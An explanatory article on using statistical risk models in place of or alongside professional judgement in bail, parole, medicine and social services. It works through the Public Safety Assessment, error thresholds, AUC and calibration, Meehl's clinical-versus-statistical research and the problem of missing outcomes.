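# Replacing human judgement with statistical models in courts, health care and social services

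## What it means to replace judgement with a statistical model

Many decisions in courts, hospitals and public agencies depend on a prediction about one person. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether the defendant will return to court, and a doctor with one free intensive care bed has to predict which patient will get worse. Traditionally, professionals make these predictions from experience and the case file. Many institutions now also use a statistical model to make a second prediction, and some act on the model's prediction alone.

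A statistical model is a fixed rule, derived from past cases, that turns recorded facts about a person into a prediction. It may be a table of points that a clerk could add up on paper, or a machine-learning system, in which a computer finds the rule by searching for patterns in data. Either way, two people with the same recorded facts get the same prediction. Professional judgement is a prediction or decision that a judge, clinician or caseworker reaches by weighing the facts without a fixed rule.

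*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, uses symbols to show how a model's prediction differs from a judge's. A model's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). U stands for facts of the case that never enter the database, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. ε is noise from fatigue or from a defendant's manner, which carries little information about what the defendant will do. Someone who trusts judges over models is in effect assuming that U improves judges' predictions more than ε worsens them. A judge and a model may also weigh the same facts differently, so the comparison depends too on whether f or g weighs them better.

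The terms for these systems are unsettled. New York City convened a task force on "automated decision systems" in 2018, and its members spent their first months unable to agree on what the phrase covered, including whether an Excel spreadsheet counted. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) describes this disagreement and a case at Stanford Medical Center, where staff blamed a "very complex algorithm" after its system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers. The system had applied rules that managers chose. Rules that officials write by hand are not a statistical model, although they can decide cases just as automatically.

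### Where institutions use them

Courts use statistical models before trial, at sentencing and in parole decisions. Doctors use them to help diagnose and treat patients, and lenders have long used them to make credit decisions, as Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *Triage Score*. Public agencies use them to ration help. For example, Santa Clara County in California has a tool that predicts which homeless people will become the most expensive users of public services, so that the county can offer them permanent housing first. Levy and colleagues think local governments find such tools attractive partly because they are short of money and partly because the public can easily see who made their hardest decisions, such as which judge released a defendant who went on to commit a crime.

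The usual output is a risk score, a number or category that indicates how likely an outcome is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most court instruments in use appear to rest on older actuarial statistics, although press coverage often calls them artificial intelligence. Even COMPAS, a commercial product that dominates public argument about the subject, seems to be close to a weighted sum. Its owner, Equivant, publishes little about it, so this description comes from researchers who tried to reconstruct it from outside. Its broad categories of input include criminal history, substance use, family and employment (R Street Institute, 2023). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working machine-learning system in this field, a model belonging to Pennsylvania's parole board that combined many decision trees.

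Machine learning improves most on simpler models when the data are rich, as with images or text, but a criminal record is usually reduced to a few numbers. Comparisons of the two approaches on such data give mixed results. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interventions over Predictions* that the tools under debate are often small changes to much older ones. Some form of risk assessment has existed in American criminal justice since the 1920s.

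### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a useful example because its whole formula is public. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the project that trains courts to use the PSA, reports in *About the Public Safety Assessment* that researchers drew on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 American jurisdictions. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, as have many counties elsewhere.

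The PSA uses nine factors covering the defendant's age, current charge, criminal history and past attendance at court. It does not use race or gender, and it does not require an interview with the defendant. It produces three separate results. The first is a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear, which APPR's *How the PSA Works* defines as missing a hearing and having the court issue a warrant or something similar as a result. The second is a score from 1 to 6 for any new arrest before the case ends. The third is a flag, present or absent, for a new arrest for a violent offence.

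Take an invented defendant, Daniel, aged 22, whom the police arrest for shoplifting. He already has another theft charge pending. He has one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), which brought a fine, and he missed a court hearing three years ago. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the scoring sheet that Arnold Ventures published under its former name, assigns him these points:

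| Factor | Daniel | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge already pending | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed hearing in past two years | No | 0 | 0 | – |
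| Missed hearing longer ago | Yes | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Result | | 4 out of 6 | 4 out of 6 | No flag |

A dash means that the factor does not count towards that result. The last step converts points into the scale. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), three or four points for failure to appear become a 4, and so do five or six points for a new arrest. The violence flag needs four points. The weights came from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how strongly each factor is associated with a yes-or-no outcome, and the developers rounded them to whole numbers.

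The rounding makes the instrument easy to check but also rather blunt. Had the police arrested Daniel after his twenty-third birthday, he would have lost two points for age and scored 3 for risk of a new arrest. In the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA, 78 per cent of people with a 3 stayed free of arrest, compared with 68 per cent of people with a 4. Both figures are high, and even someone in the upper half of the scale will probably not be arrested again.

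The PSA contains no recommendation for the judge. Each jurisdiction writes its own table, called a release conditions matrix or decision-making framework, that turns pairs of scores into levels of supervision. These tables are local policy, so Daniel's two 4s would lead to very different supervision depending on where the police arrested him. In California, Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts him on the lowest level. Tuolumne County (2024), next door, adds a monthly check of his criminal record but no appointments. Under the New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), he would have one telephone call and one meeting a month. In Louisiana, the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* prescribes "intensive supervision", with two calls and two meetings.

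The matrix may also include factors unrelated to the prediction, so the recommendation a judge receives from a risk assessment can be independent of the predicted risk. Hassan Travis, whom New Jersey prosecutors charged with first-degree robbery in 2017, had no record and scored 1 on both scales, the lowest possible. The printout still recommended against his release, because the state's framework does so for anyone facing that charge. The New Jersey Supreme Court heard his case in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018) and ruled that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot by itself justify detention, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence.

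### Degrees of replacement

Replacing judgement is a matter of degree, and four degrees are worth keeping apart.

In the weakest form of replacement, the model supplies a score that the judge reads alongside everything else and uses as they see fit. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that one judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, treated the PSA this way. He looked at the two scales and the events they were based on, and paid little attention to the recommendation printed underneath.

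A recommendation that the professional can override goes further, because it names an action. An override is a person's decision that departs from the model's recommendation, and at this degree of replacement the professional can make one freely. The officials who set bail in Dane County worked under this arrangement.

When a model's recommendation is the default, it stands unless the professional gives a reason for departing from it. New Jersey law requires a court to explain its decision when it does not follow the recommendation. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* proposes a similar duty for courts generally, arguing that it would discourage arbitrary departures while leaving judges free to respond to unusual cases. The requirement makes departing from the recommendation more work than following it.

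In full automation, the output of a model or rule takes effect without a person deciding the case. The three weaker degrees are forms of decision support, in which a person makes the decision with the model's output as advice.

These labels describe how a particular decision is made, so the same software can replace judgement to different degrees in different decisions. In Dane County, the printout was only advice on bail. But defendants referred to the court's pretrial office also needed a level of supervision, and the officials on the bench rarely specified one in hearings that typically lasted three to seven minutes. If there was a printout, the office simply applied the level on it, so the printout came close to settling that question. An official statement that "the judge always decides" is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is advising on a decision or nearly settling it.

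### Errors, thresholds and what a score means

A prediction about a person can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a person the model flags as high risk who would not have had the outcome. A false negative is a person the model does not flag who did have it. The number of each depends on the threshold, the lowest score that counts as high risk, which somebody has to choose.

The table shows an invented model applied to 1,000 released defendants. The police rearrest 200 of them before trial, so the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome, is 20 per cent. The model sorts the 1,000 defendants into five groups of equal size. For each row, the last two columns give the errors that result if the court flags everyone in that row and the rows below it.

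| Predicted risk | People | New arrest | No new arrest | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 190 | 800 | 0 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 | 610 | 10 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 | 430 | 30 |
| 25% | 200 | 50 | 150 | 270 | 70 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

If the court flags only the bottom row, it catches 80 of the 200 people who are later rearrested, misses the other 120, and wrongly flags 120 people who are not rearrested. Lowering the threshold to 25 per cent catches 50 more people but adds 150 false positives, or three for each additional person caught. Lowering it again to 20 per cent adds four for each. Only a better model can reduce both kinds of error at once.

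The best risk threshold for a court depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed case does r times as much harm as a false alarm, total harm is smallest when the court flags everyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + r). A court that considers a missed case three times worse should set the threshold at 25 per cent, and one that considers it nine times worse should set it at 10 per cent. Because r cannot be determined statistically, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. Two courts that use the same model but different values of r will detain different people, even if neither makes an arithmetic mistake.

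The share of correct predictions, which most people call accuracy, is a poor guide here. Flagging the bottom row gives 760 correct predictions out of 1,000, while flagging nobody gives 800. The rarer the outcome, the higher a model that flags nobody scores on this measure.

Researchers mostly use a different measure, the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. Counting ties as half, the person with the new arrest scores higher in 114,000 of them, so the AUC is 0.71. Real instruments do about as well. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, covering six pretrial tools including the PSA and COMPAS, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. For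 sentencing tools, values in the larger studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Such scores are informative, but much less so than most people would assume from the word "prediction".

Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely predicted rates match actual rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 per cent of people scored at 20 per cent have the outcome. The invented model is perfectly calibrated. If someone doubled every percentage in its first column, the order of the groups and the AUC would stay the same, but a judge would believe that the last group had an 80 per cent chance of a new arrest when the true figure was 40 per cent. Conversely, a model that gave all 1,000 people a risk of 20 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling them apart.

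This matters in practice because rates differ from place to place. Where researchers developed the PSA, 32 per cent of people who scored 4 on its new-arrest scale were arrested again. In Missouri, Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* gives 22 per cent for the same score. A judge there who relied on the original figure would overestimate the risk by nearly half. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* warns that a jurisdiction new to the PSA will not know its own rates until it has used the tool and analysed the results, so it must write its first matrix without them. Published research is of limited help because very few validation studies report calibration.

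When an outcome has a low base rate, even a model that ranks people well can produce mostly false alarms. With the threshold at 40 per cent, the invented model catches two in five of those with the outcome and wrongly flags 15 per cent of those without it. Of the 200 people it flags, 80 are true cases. If those two rates stayed the same but only 20 people in 1,000 had the outcome, the model would flag 155 people, of whom 8 would be true cases. Violent crime and serious injury to a child are both rare enough that a flag for either will usually be a false alarm.

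### Three questions about any model

An AUC describes a model in isolation, but a court or hospital needs to know more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that public debate tends to conflate: how well the model predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than the people who now make the decision, and what changes when those people receive its advice but remain free to ignore it.

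A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A model with an AUC of 0.71 predicts better than chance, but judges might do as well or better. A model that beats judges in a comparison on paper may still change nothing in the courtroom if they disregard it or already agree with it in most cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the randomised trial in Dane County found a negligible effect on judges' decisions overall. That result does not show whether the model predicts better than chance or better than judges. Records of past cases are enough to establish how well a model ranks released defendants, but measuring its effect on judges requires comparing judges who have its advice with judges who do not.

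### The argument for adoption

Supporters of these models start from the weaknesses of unaided judgement. Brookings cites a jurisdiction in which some judges released about half of the defendants before them and others almost 90 per cent, and it says simple models could make decisions more consistent, more accurate and easier to inspect. Critics reply that the models treat people as members of groups, are shielded from scrutiny by trade secrecy, reproduce bias and may not change much in practice. Each side often answers points that the other has not made. Written out as an argument, the case for adoption concludes that an institution should let a model advise or replace its professionals on a given decision, and it needs five premises.

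The importance of each premise depends on how far the model replaces human judgement. When a score is only for information, nearly everything depends on the fourth premise, since a judge who ignores the score cannot benefit from its accuracy. Full automation removes the person who might ignore the score, but that person could also have noticed an odd case or explained the result, so the fifth premise becomes much harder to satisfy.

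1. The model predicts the outcome more accurately than the professionals whose judgement it would advise or replace.
2. It predicts the right thing. The PSA counts arrests, which are not the same as crimes. And a risk score estimates what will happen if nobody intervenes, as Imai and colleagues point out, so it cannot show whether intervening would help.
3. Its errors fall fairly across groups, such as black and white defendants or men and women.
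4. The gain in accuracy survives use in real institutions, where busy people may overrule the model, defer to it too readily or apply it to a decision for which nobody designed it.
5. The people affected can still get reasons and appeal. APPR's rules require every report to list a defendant's results on all nine factors, which gives a lawyer something to check; Barabas and colleagues found that defendants typically receive their final scores without any right to see the calculation.

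## Whether statistical rules predict better than professionals

Research on the accuracy of statistical rules began with parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess collected the records of 1,000 men on parole from each of three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his type of offence and whether he had held a job, and worked out how often men in each category violated parole. A man's score was the number of facts that put him in a category with a below-average violation rate. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) reprints Burgess's table for 1,000 of the men. Of the 68 men who scored 16 or more, one violated parole. Of the 25 who scored below five, 19 did.

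Two prison psychiatrists had also judged the men's prospects, and Burgess's report of 1928 compared their predictions with his own.

| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Points, threshold of ten | 86% | 51% |
| Points, threshold of seven | 76% | 69% |

The last two rows describe the same men and use the same points, but with different thresholds for predicting success. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, predicts success at ten points or more. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 figures, reported in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, fit a threshold of seven. With a threshold of ten, the points predict both success and failure at least as well as either psychiatrist. With a threshold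 of seven, they are worse than both psychiatrists at predicting success but much better at predicting failure.

The comparison has flaws that could favour either side. The psychiatrists could call a case doubtful, and nobody knows how many hard cases they set aside, whereas everyone had to be classified under the points system. Burgess, however, may have tested his table on the same men he used to build it. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, state that expert opinion had settled beforehand which facts were favourable. Schuessler says instead that the points were based on the violation rates in the records, and Burgess (1936), in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, describes the general method in much the same way. If Schuessler is right, the table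 was based on outcomes that the psychiatrists did not know.

The gain over using no model was also small. Since 285 of the 1,000 men violated parole, predicting success for every man would have been right 715 times. Using the points gives 722 correct predictions with a threshold of ten and 757 with a threshold of seven.

### Meehl's question

Meehl generalized these comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a statistical model or a professional predicts more accurately on average over many cases, when only a few outcomes are possible and both have the same fixed set of data.

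These restrictions leave a good deal to professionals. Recht notes that Meehl thought their expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Professionals may also be needed to produce the data. A psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn can go into a formula like any other fact if somebody records it. Meehl's question is whether a professional or a formula should combine the facts once they have been collected.

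One of Meehl's examples was a study of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk predicted their grades by entering their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, had the same two numbers plus further test results, an eight-page form the student had filled in, and an interview. Among men, the correlation with actual grades was 0.45 for the clerk's predictions and 0.35 for the counsellors'. Among women, the figures were 0.70 and 0.69. Meehl saw no significant difference in 1954, although he and Grove later called the gap among men significant. The counsellors did not predict better than the clerk for either group, despite having the interview and extra tests.

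Another study in the book suggests why. Skilled readers of case interviews rated particular features of each case, and the predictions of a crude formula based on their ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the outcomes of new cases. When the readers predicted those outcomes themselves, they did no better than chance and disagreed with one another. They could pick out the relevant facts but not combine them into accurate predictions. People may also use far fewer facts than they think. In a bail experiment cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of three quarters of the participants.

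Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on the standard for relevance. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the professionals' or better. He was still cautious, because nearly all of the studies were about predicting reoffending, success in education or recovery from serious mental illness.

Two later reviews were much larger. Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies on health and human behaviour in 2000, which Grove and Meehl had summarised in 1996. They counted a study as favouring the formula or the professional only if the difference in accuracy was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. On this basis, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly even and 8 favoured the professional. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked at 48 predictions. According to Recht, 52 per cent favoured statistical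 methods, 38 per cent were about equal and 10 per cent favoured professionals.

In Grove's review, statistical formulas tied with professionals as often as they beat them, so the usual summary that models beat experts is a little too strong. Grove and Meehl count ties in favour of the formula because it is usually cheaper, which is a fair point about cost but not evidence of greater accuracy. Their better argument is that the professionals had at least as much information as the formula in every study, and more in most. Experience and training made little difference to how the professionals compared with the formula, and the eight studies in which the professionals did better had no obvious feature in common.

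### Why scoring on average favours the model

Recht thinks that Meehl's conditions produce this result almost by definition. Let x stand for the recorded facts about a person, and suppose that everyone with the same x must get the same prediction, p. Let q be the share of people with that x who have the outcome. If S(p, 1) is the score for predicting p when the outcome happens, and S(p, 0) the score when it does not, the average score for this group is

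q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The only fact about these people in this expression is q, the rate of the outcome among them, so the best prediction depends only on q and the scoring method. A professional with the same data can at best match that prediction.

Suppose 100 people have identical records and 30 of them will have the outcome. A model that predicts "no" for all of them is right 70 times. A professional who knows from experience that about 30 in 100 such people have the outcome, but can't tell which, might say "yes" to 30 of them. On average, 9 of the 30 "yes" predictions and 49 of the 70 "no" predictions will be right, for a total of 58. The professional gets 12 fewer right than the model because they try to match the number of "yes" predictions to the overall rate.

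The professional still does worse when predictions are scored as probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Giving all 100 people a probability of 30 per cent scores 0.21, saying "no" to everyone scores 0.30, and the professional's scattered answers score 0.42.

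Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of scoring rule determines which method does better. He does not conclude that institutions should always use the model. A doctor or a trial judge often considers benefits that an average leaves out, and the person affected cares more about their own result than about the average. But people who claim that professionals *predict* better have usually already accepted scoring by averages.

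This argument concerns the true rate q for the people now being assessed, but an institution has only an estimate from past cases. The estimate can be poor because there are few cases or the facts are uninformative, and it can go out of date. Illinois started using prediction in parole work in 1933 and had a new table by 1938, based on 9,000 cases. Schuessler reports that 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 violated parole less often than the table predicted, by about 13 per cent on average. A table for federal prisoners went out of date even faster. Its scores ranked the original 5,683 men neatly, but among 2,838 men released in the following six months the pattern was erratic and may have been due to chance.

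Professional judgement can go out of date too. Grove and Meehl point out that clinic staff trained elsewhere under other supervisors bring habits that nobody has tested on the local patients. A model's errors are at least easy to count. Lloyd Ohlin showed that the Illinois table predicted violation rates reasonably well if it was corrected every year with the results of men who had just finished their first year on parole. Recht's argument gives little reason to trust a particular model that isn't kept up to date in this way.

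### The broken leg

The best-known objection to Meehl's case for statistical rules is an example he gave himself. An actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict that he stays at home, and the table's prediction will be wrong.

Meehl accepted that professionals sometimes notice things like this, but replied that somebody should check how often they are right when they do. He wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word", because one can collect the cases in which a clinician said that a patient was different from the people in the table and count how often the clinician was right.

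A professional can have real insight and still make fewer correct predictions than the model. In the group of 100, suppose a caseworker changes the prediction from "no" to "yes" for ten people who seem more troubled than their files suggest. If seven of them have the outcome, the number of correct predictions rises from 70 to 74. If four do, it falls to 68. Four in ten is still above the group's rate of three in ten, so the caseworker's impression is informative, but not enough to justify a "yes". A broken leg makes a trip to the cinema nearly impossible, but few facts about a defendant or a patient are as decisive. The caseworker's impression would be more useful as another input to the model, where it could raise the estimated risk without changing the prediction.

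There is some evidence on how often people notice facts that justify departing from a statistical prediction. Meehl's book describes 14 counsellors who predicted the grades of 543 students after interviewing each of them. Eleven were less accurate than an equation with two variables, and three were more accurate, but not significantly. When counsellors saw the equation's prediction before making their own, they still tended to be less accurate than the equation alone, although this difference was of borderline significance.

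Some critics argue that every case has particulars that override the statistical prediction. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that a delinquent from a group in which 80 per cent reoffend does not himself have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending, because the pattern of his own life makes it certain whether he will. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint in medicine by asking how a doctor could learn anything from earlier patients if each patient is unique. Grove and Meehl give the example of a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one live round and another with five. He would not consider the odds irrelevant just because he is an individual.

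Hill and Grove seem right that a rate is the best guide when nothing more is known. Allport's point still holds in a weaker form, because the rate depends on which facts define the group, and a person can belong to many groups with different rates. A score of 30 per cent describes people with the same recorded facts, and a different set of facts could give the same person a score of 10 or 60 per cent.

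### Where doctors do as well as the rules

Medicine provides the main evidence on the other side. Doctors have many clinical prediction rules, short checklists or points tables for judging, for example, whether a patient may have a blood clot in the lung. *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies of 13 conditions in which a rule and a doctor assessed the same patients. It recorded how many patients the rule and the doctor each cleared of the condition, and how many of those cleared turned out to have it.

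No rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients than the doctor in any of the 46 comparisons. In five of them, the doctor also had the rule's result. The table covers the other 41, and "better" there means better on one measure and no worse on the other.

| Review | Model better | About equal | Mixed | Professional better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues, 136 studies | 47% | 47% | – | 6% |
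| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 48 predictions | 52% | 38% | – | 10% |
| Sanders and colleagues, 41 comparisons | 17% | 39% | 10% | 34% |

The way researchers measured accuracy probably matters more than whether the setting was medical, since Grove's review included medical diagnosis and the eight wins for professionals did not cluster there. The older reviews mostly reduced each study to one number for accuracy. Sanders and colleagues counted the two kinds of error separately, and they think most of the differences they found come from thresholds. The designers of a rule often set its threshold very low so that it misses almost nobody, but it then sends many healthy people for tests. A doctor's threshold is implicit and varies between doctors. Two forecasters who rank patients equally well can therefore get quite different results on these measures, just as Burgess's points did with the threshold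 at seven and at ten.

The rules also faced a stricter test than in some of the early studies in Meehl's book, which fitted the formula to the same group that it then predicted. Sanders and colleagues accepted a study only if it tested the rule on patients from a different time, place or setting from those used to develop it. The doctors may have had some help too, because in many studies they filled in a structured form as they examined the patient, and there is evidence that this improves diagnosis.

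None of this evidence is very good. Sanders and colleagues found a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts in 27 of the 31 studies. The most common problem was that the people who interpreted the test for the true diagnosis already knew the rule's result or the doctor's judgement. Most studies that applied the rule afterwards from records also left unclear whether the researchers already knew the true diagnosis, which would favour the rule. Other problems favoured the doctors. In two of three studies of ankle and foot injuries, doctors appeared much more efficient than the Ottawa ankle rules, a checklist for deciding who needs an X-ray. Those doctors probably knew that the patient would be X-rayed anyway or that they could order the X-ray themselves, so wrongly answering "no fracture" carried little risk. In a French randomised trial that tested the same rules on real decisions,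 doctors using their own judgement sent 99.6 per cent of patients for an X-ray, compared with 79 per cent under the rules.

The review weakens any claim that statistical models always predict better than professionals. In a hospital, whether a rule does better depends on the rule itself, its threshold and how the hospital weighs a missed clot against an unnecessary scan.

### Predicting rearrest in the laboratory

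Courts are harder to study because a judge's decision depends on more than a prediction, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Some researchers avoid these problems by asking members of the public to predict rearrest from short descriptions of real defendants whose later record is known.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, recruited 400 people online and asked them to predict whether defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Each participant read descriptions of 50 defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and criminal record. Participants were right about 62 per cent of the time on average, and a majority vote of 20 participants was right 67 per cent of the time. COMPAS, a commercial tool, was right in 65 per cent of the same cases. An equation that used only age and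 the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

Lin and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment under the same conditions and got nearly the same result. When they changed the conditions, statistical models predicted better than people on three other datasets, and also when both had more risk factors to use. The gap was especially wide when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right.

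Participants who see the true result after every case soon learn roughly how many defendants are rearrested, and can stop saying "yes" too often. Those without this feedback have to guess the base rate as well as rank the defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore think the public's good performance in Dressel and Farid's study was probably an artefact of its design. Judges work under conditions closer to those without feedback, because they can't learn whether the defendants they jail would have been rearrested, and they hear about the others weeks or months later, if at all. Doctors who order a scan may have the answer the same day, which could partly explain why doctors compare better with models than counsellors do.

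The experiments were also artificial in a way that favoured the participants, who saw a few relevant facts in a consistent format. A judge also has to consider police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner. Some of that material is informative and some is noise, so an experiment without it cannot show whether it makes judges' predictions better or worse. Most participants were not judges either. The two studies support the claim that models predict rearrest at least as well as untrained people with the same facts, and clearly better when those people get no feedback. Studies of judges use their actual decisions, and have to account for the missing outcomes.

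### How much anyone can predict

A model may predict better than a professional and still often be wrong. Pretrial tools have AUC values of 0.64 to 0.73. This means that when a defendant who had the outcome is paired with one who did not, the tools give the higher risk score to the wrong defendant in 27 to 36 of every 100 pairs. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite an older meta-analysis of 68 studies from 13 countries, which found average AUCs of 0.66 for any offending, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. Results for the same kind of tool also vary a lot between studies. One estimate for a sentencing instrument was 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

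These figures suggest little progress in a century. Burgess's table scores about 0.79 on the same measure, although that figure would be inflated if he tested the table on the same men he used to build it. Schuessler describes a study that gives a fairer picture of the early work. It covered 22 published tables, mostly on parole and delinquency, which reduced errors by an average of 16 per cent compared with making the same prediction for everyone. Most candidates had scores close to the overall rate, so the tables added almost nothing for them. Collecting more facts of the same sort did not help either. Ohlin found that 12 of Burgess's 21 items predicted as well as the full set.

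The Fragile Families Challenge was a much larger test of whether better data and methods would change this. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. They gave 160 research teams almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 American families, from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could use any method, and the organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

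Entries in the Challenge were scored by R², where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best machine learning models. Even very full records were of little use in predicting what happened to a family six years later. No professionals took part, so the Challenge does not show whether a social worker would have done better or worse.

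### Whether newer methods raise the ceiling

Recht's algebra helps separate two things machine learning might do. It might more accurately estimate the rate q for people with a given record, or use a fuller record, which divides people into finer groups with different rates.

Machine learning can add little to a points table when the record is as short as the PSA's nine factors. A points table can get close to the true rates from such data, and no method can do better than the true rates. This may be why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no consistent advantage for machine learning on criminal records. In one simulation of bail decisions, machine learning did much better than judges, but the simulation had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

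Recording more facts about people can make predictions more accurate. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 people with identical records have the outcome. Suppose a previously unrecorded fact splits the 100 into 60 people with a 10 per cent rate and 40 with a 60 per cent rate. Predicting "no" for the 60 and "yes" for the 40 is right 54 + 24 = 78 times, up from 70 when predicting "no" for everyone. A better statistical method could not have produced the eight extra correct predictions from the old records.

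Language models, which are machine-learning systems trained on very large amounts of text, can process case notes, letters and police reports directly. Earlier statistical models could use these documents only after somebody had coded them by hand. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed electronic health records, so the range of data a machine can use keeps growing. This also partly weakens the broken-leg objection. If a nurse has written in the notes that the patient broke a leg on Tuesday, a model that processes the notes can use that fact too, and the professional has an advantage only when relevant facts weren't written down.

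It is still unclear how much using free text improves accuracy in practice. None of the court instruments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe works from free text. Researchers have tried a language model on bail cases, but the reviews of predictive accuracy cover older tools. In the Fragile Families study, thousands of extra variables added little accuracy, which is a reason for caution. But those variables were mostly survey answers, and a caseworker's notes might contain something that a survey misses.

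How an institution uses the language model also matters. If developers train it on past cases with known outcomes and test it on new ones, it is an ordinary statistical model and Recht's argument applies to it. If a caseworker pastes in a file and asks for an opinion, nobody has fitted the answer to local outcomes, and rewording the same facts may change it. The evidence since Burgess has very little bearing on predictions of that kind, and an agency that wanted to rely on them would have to count how often they were right, as Meehl asked of clinicians.

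## Comparing a model with decisions when outcomes are missing

Researchers could compare the clerk in Minnesota with the counsellors because the students got grades whatever anyone had predicted. But when a judge deciding bail jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. The decision determines whose outcomes enter the records, which is called the problem of selective labels. Similarly, an employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done the job, and a hospital has test results only for patients whom a doctor chose to test. Burgess's parole table had the same gap, since it covered only men who had been released.

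Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 60 of them, and the police rearrest 12 of the 60. A court that followed a certain model would also have released 60 people, but not the same 60.

| | Judge released | Judge jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Model would release | 40 people, 5 rearrests | 20 people, outcome unknown |
| Model would jail | 20 people, 7 rearrests | 20 people, outcome unknown |

The judge also released 40 of the people the model would release, and 5 of them were rearrested. The judge jailed the other 20, and anywhere from none to all of them might have been rearrested if released. The model's total is therefore between 5 and 25, compared with 12 for the judge. The model leads to fewer rearrests than the judge only if fewer than 7 of those 20 people would have been rearrested, and the court's records do not contain that number.

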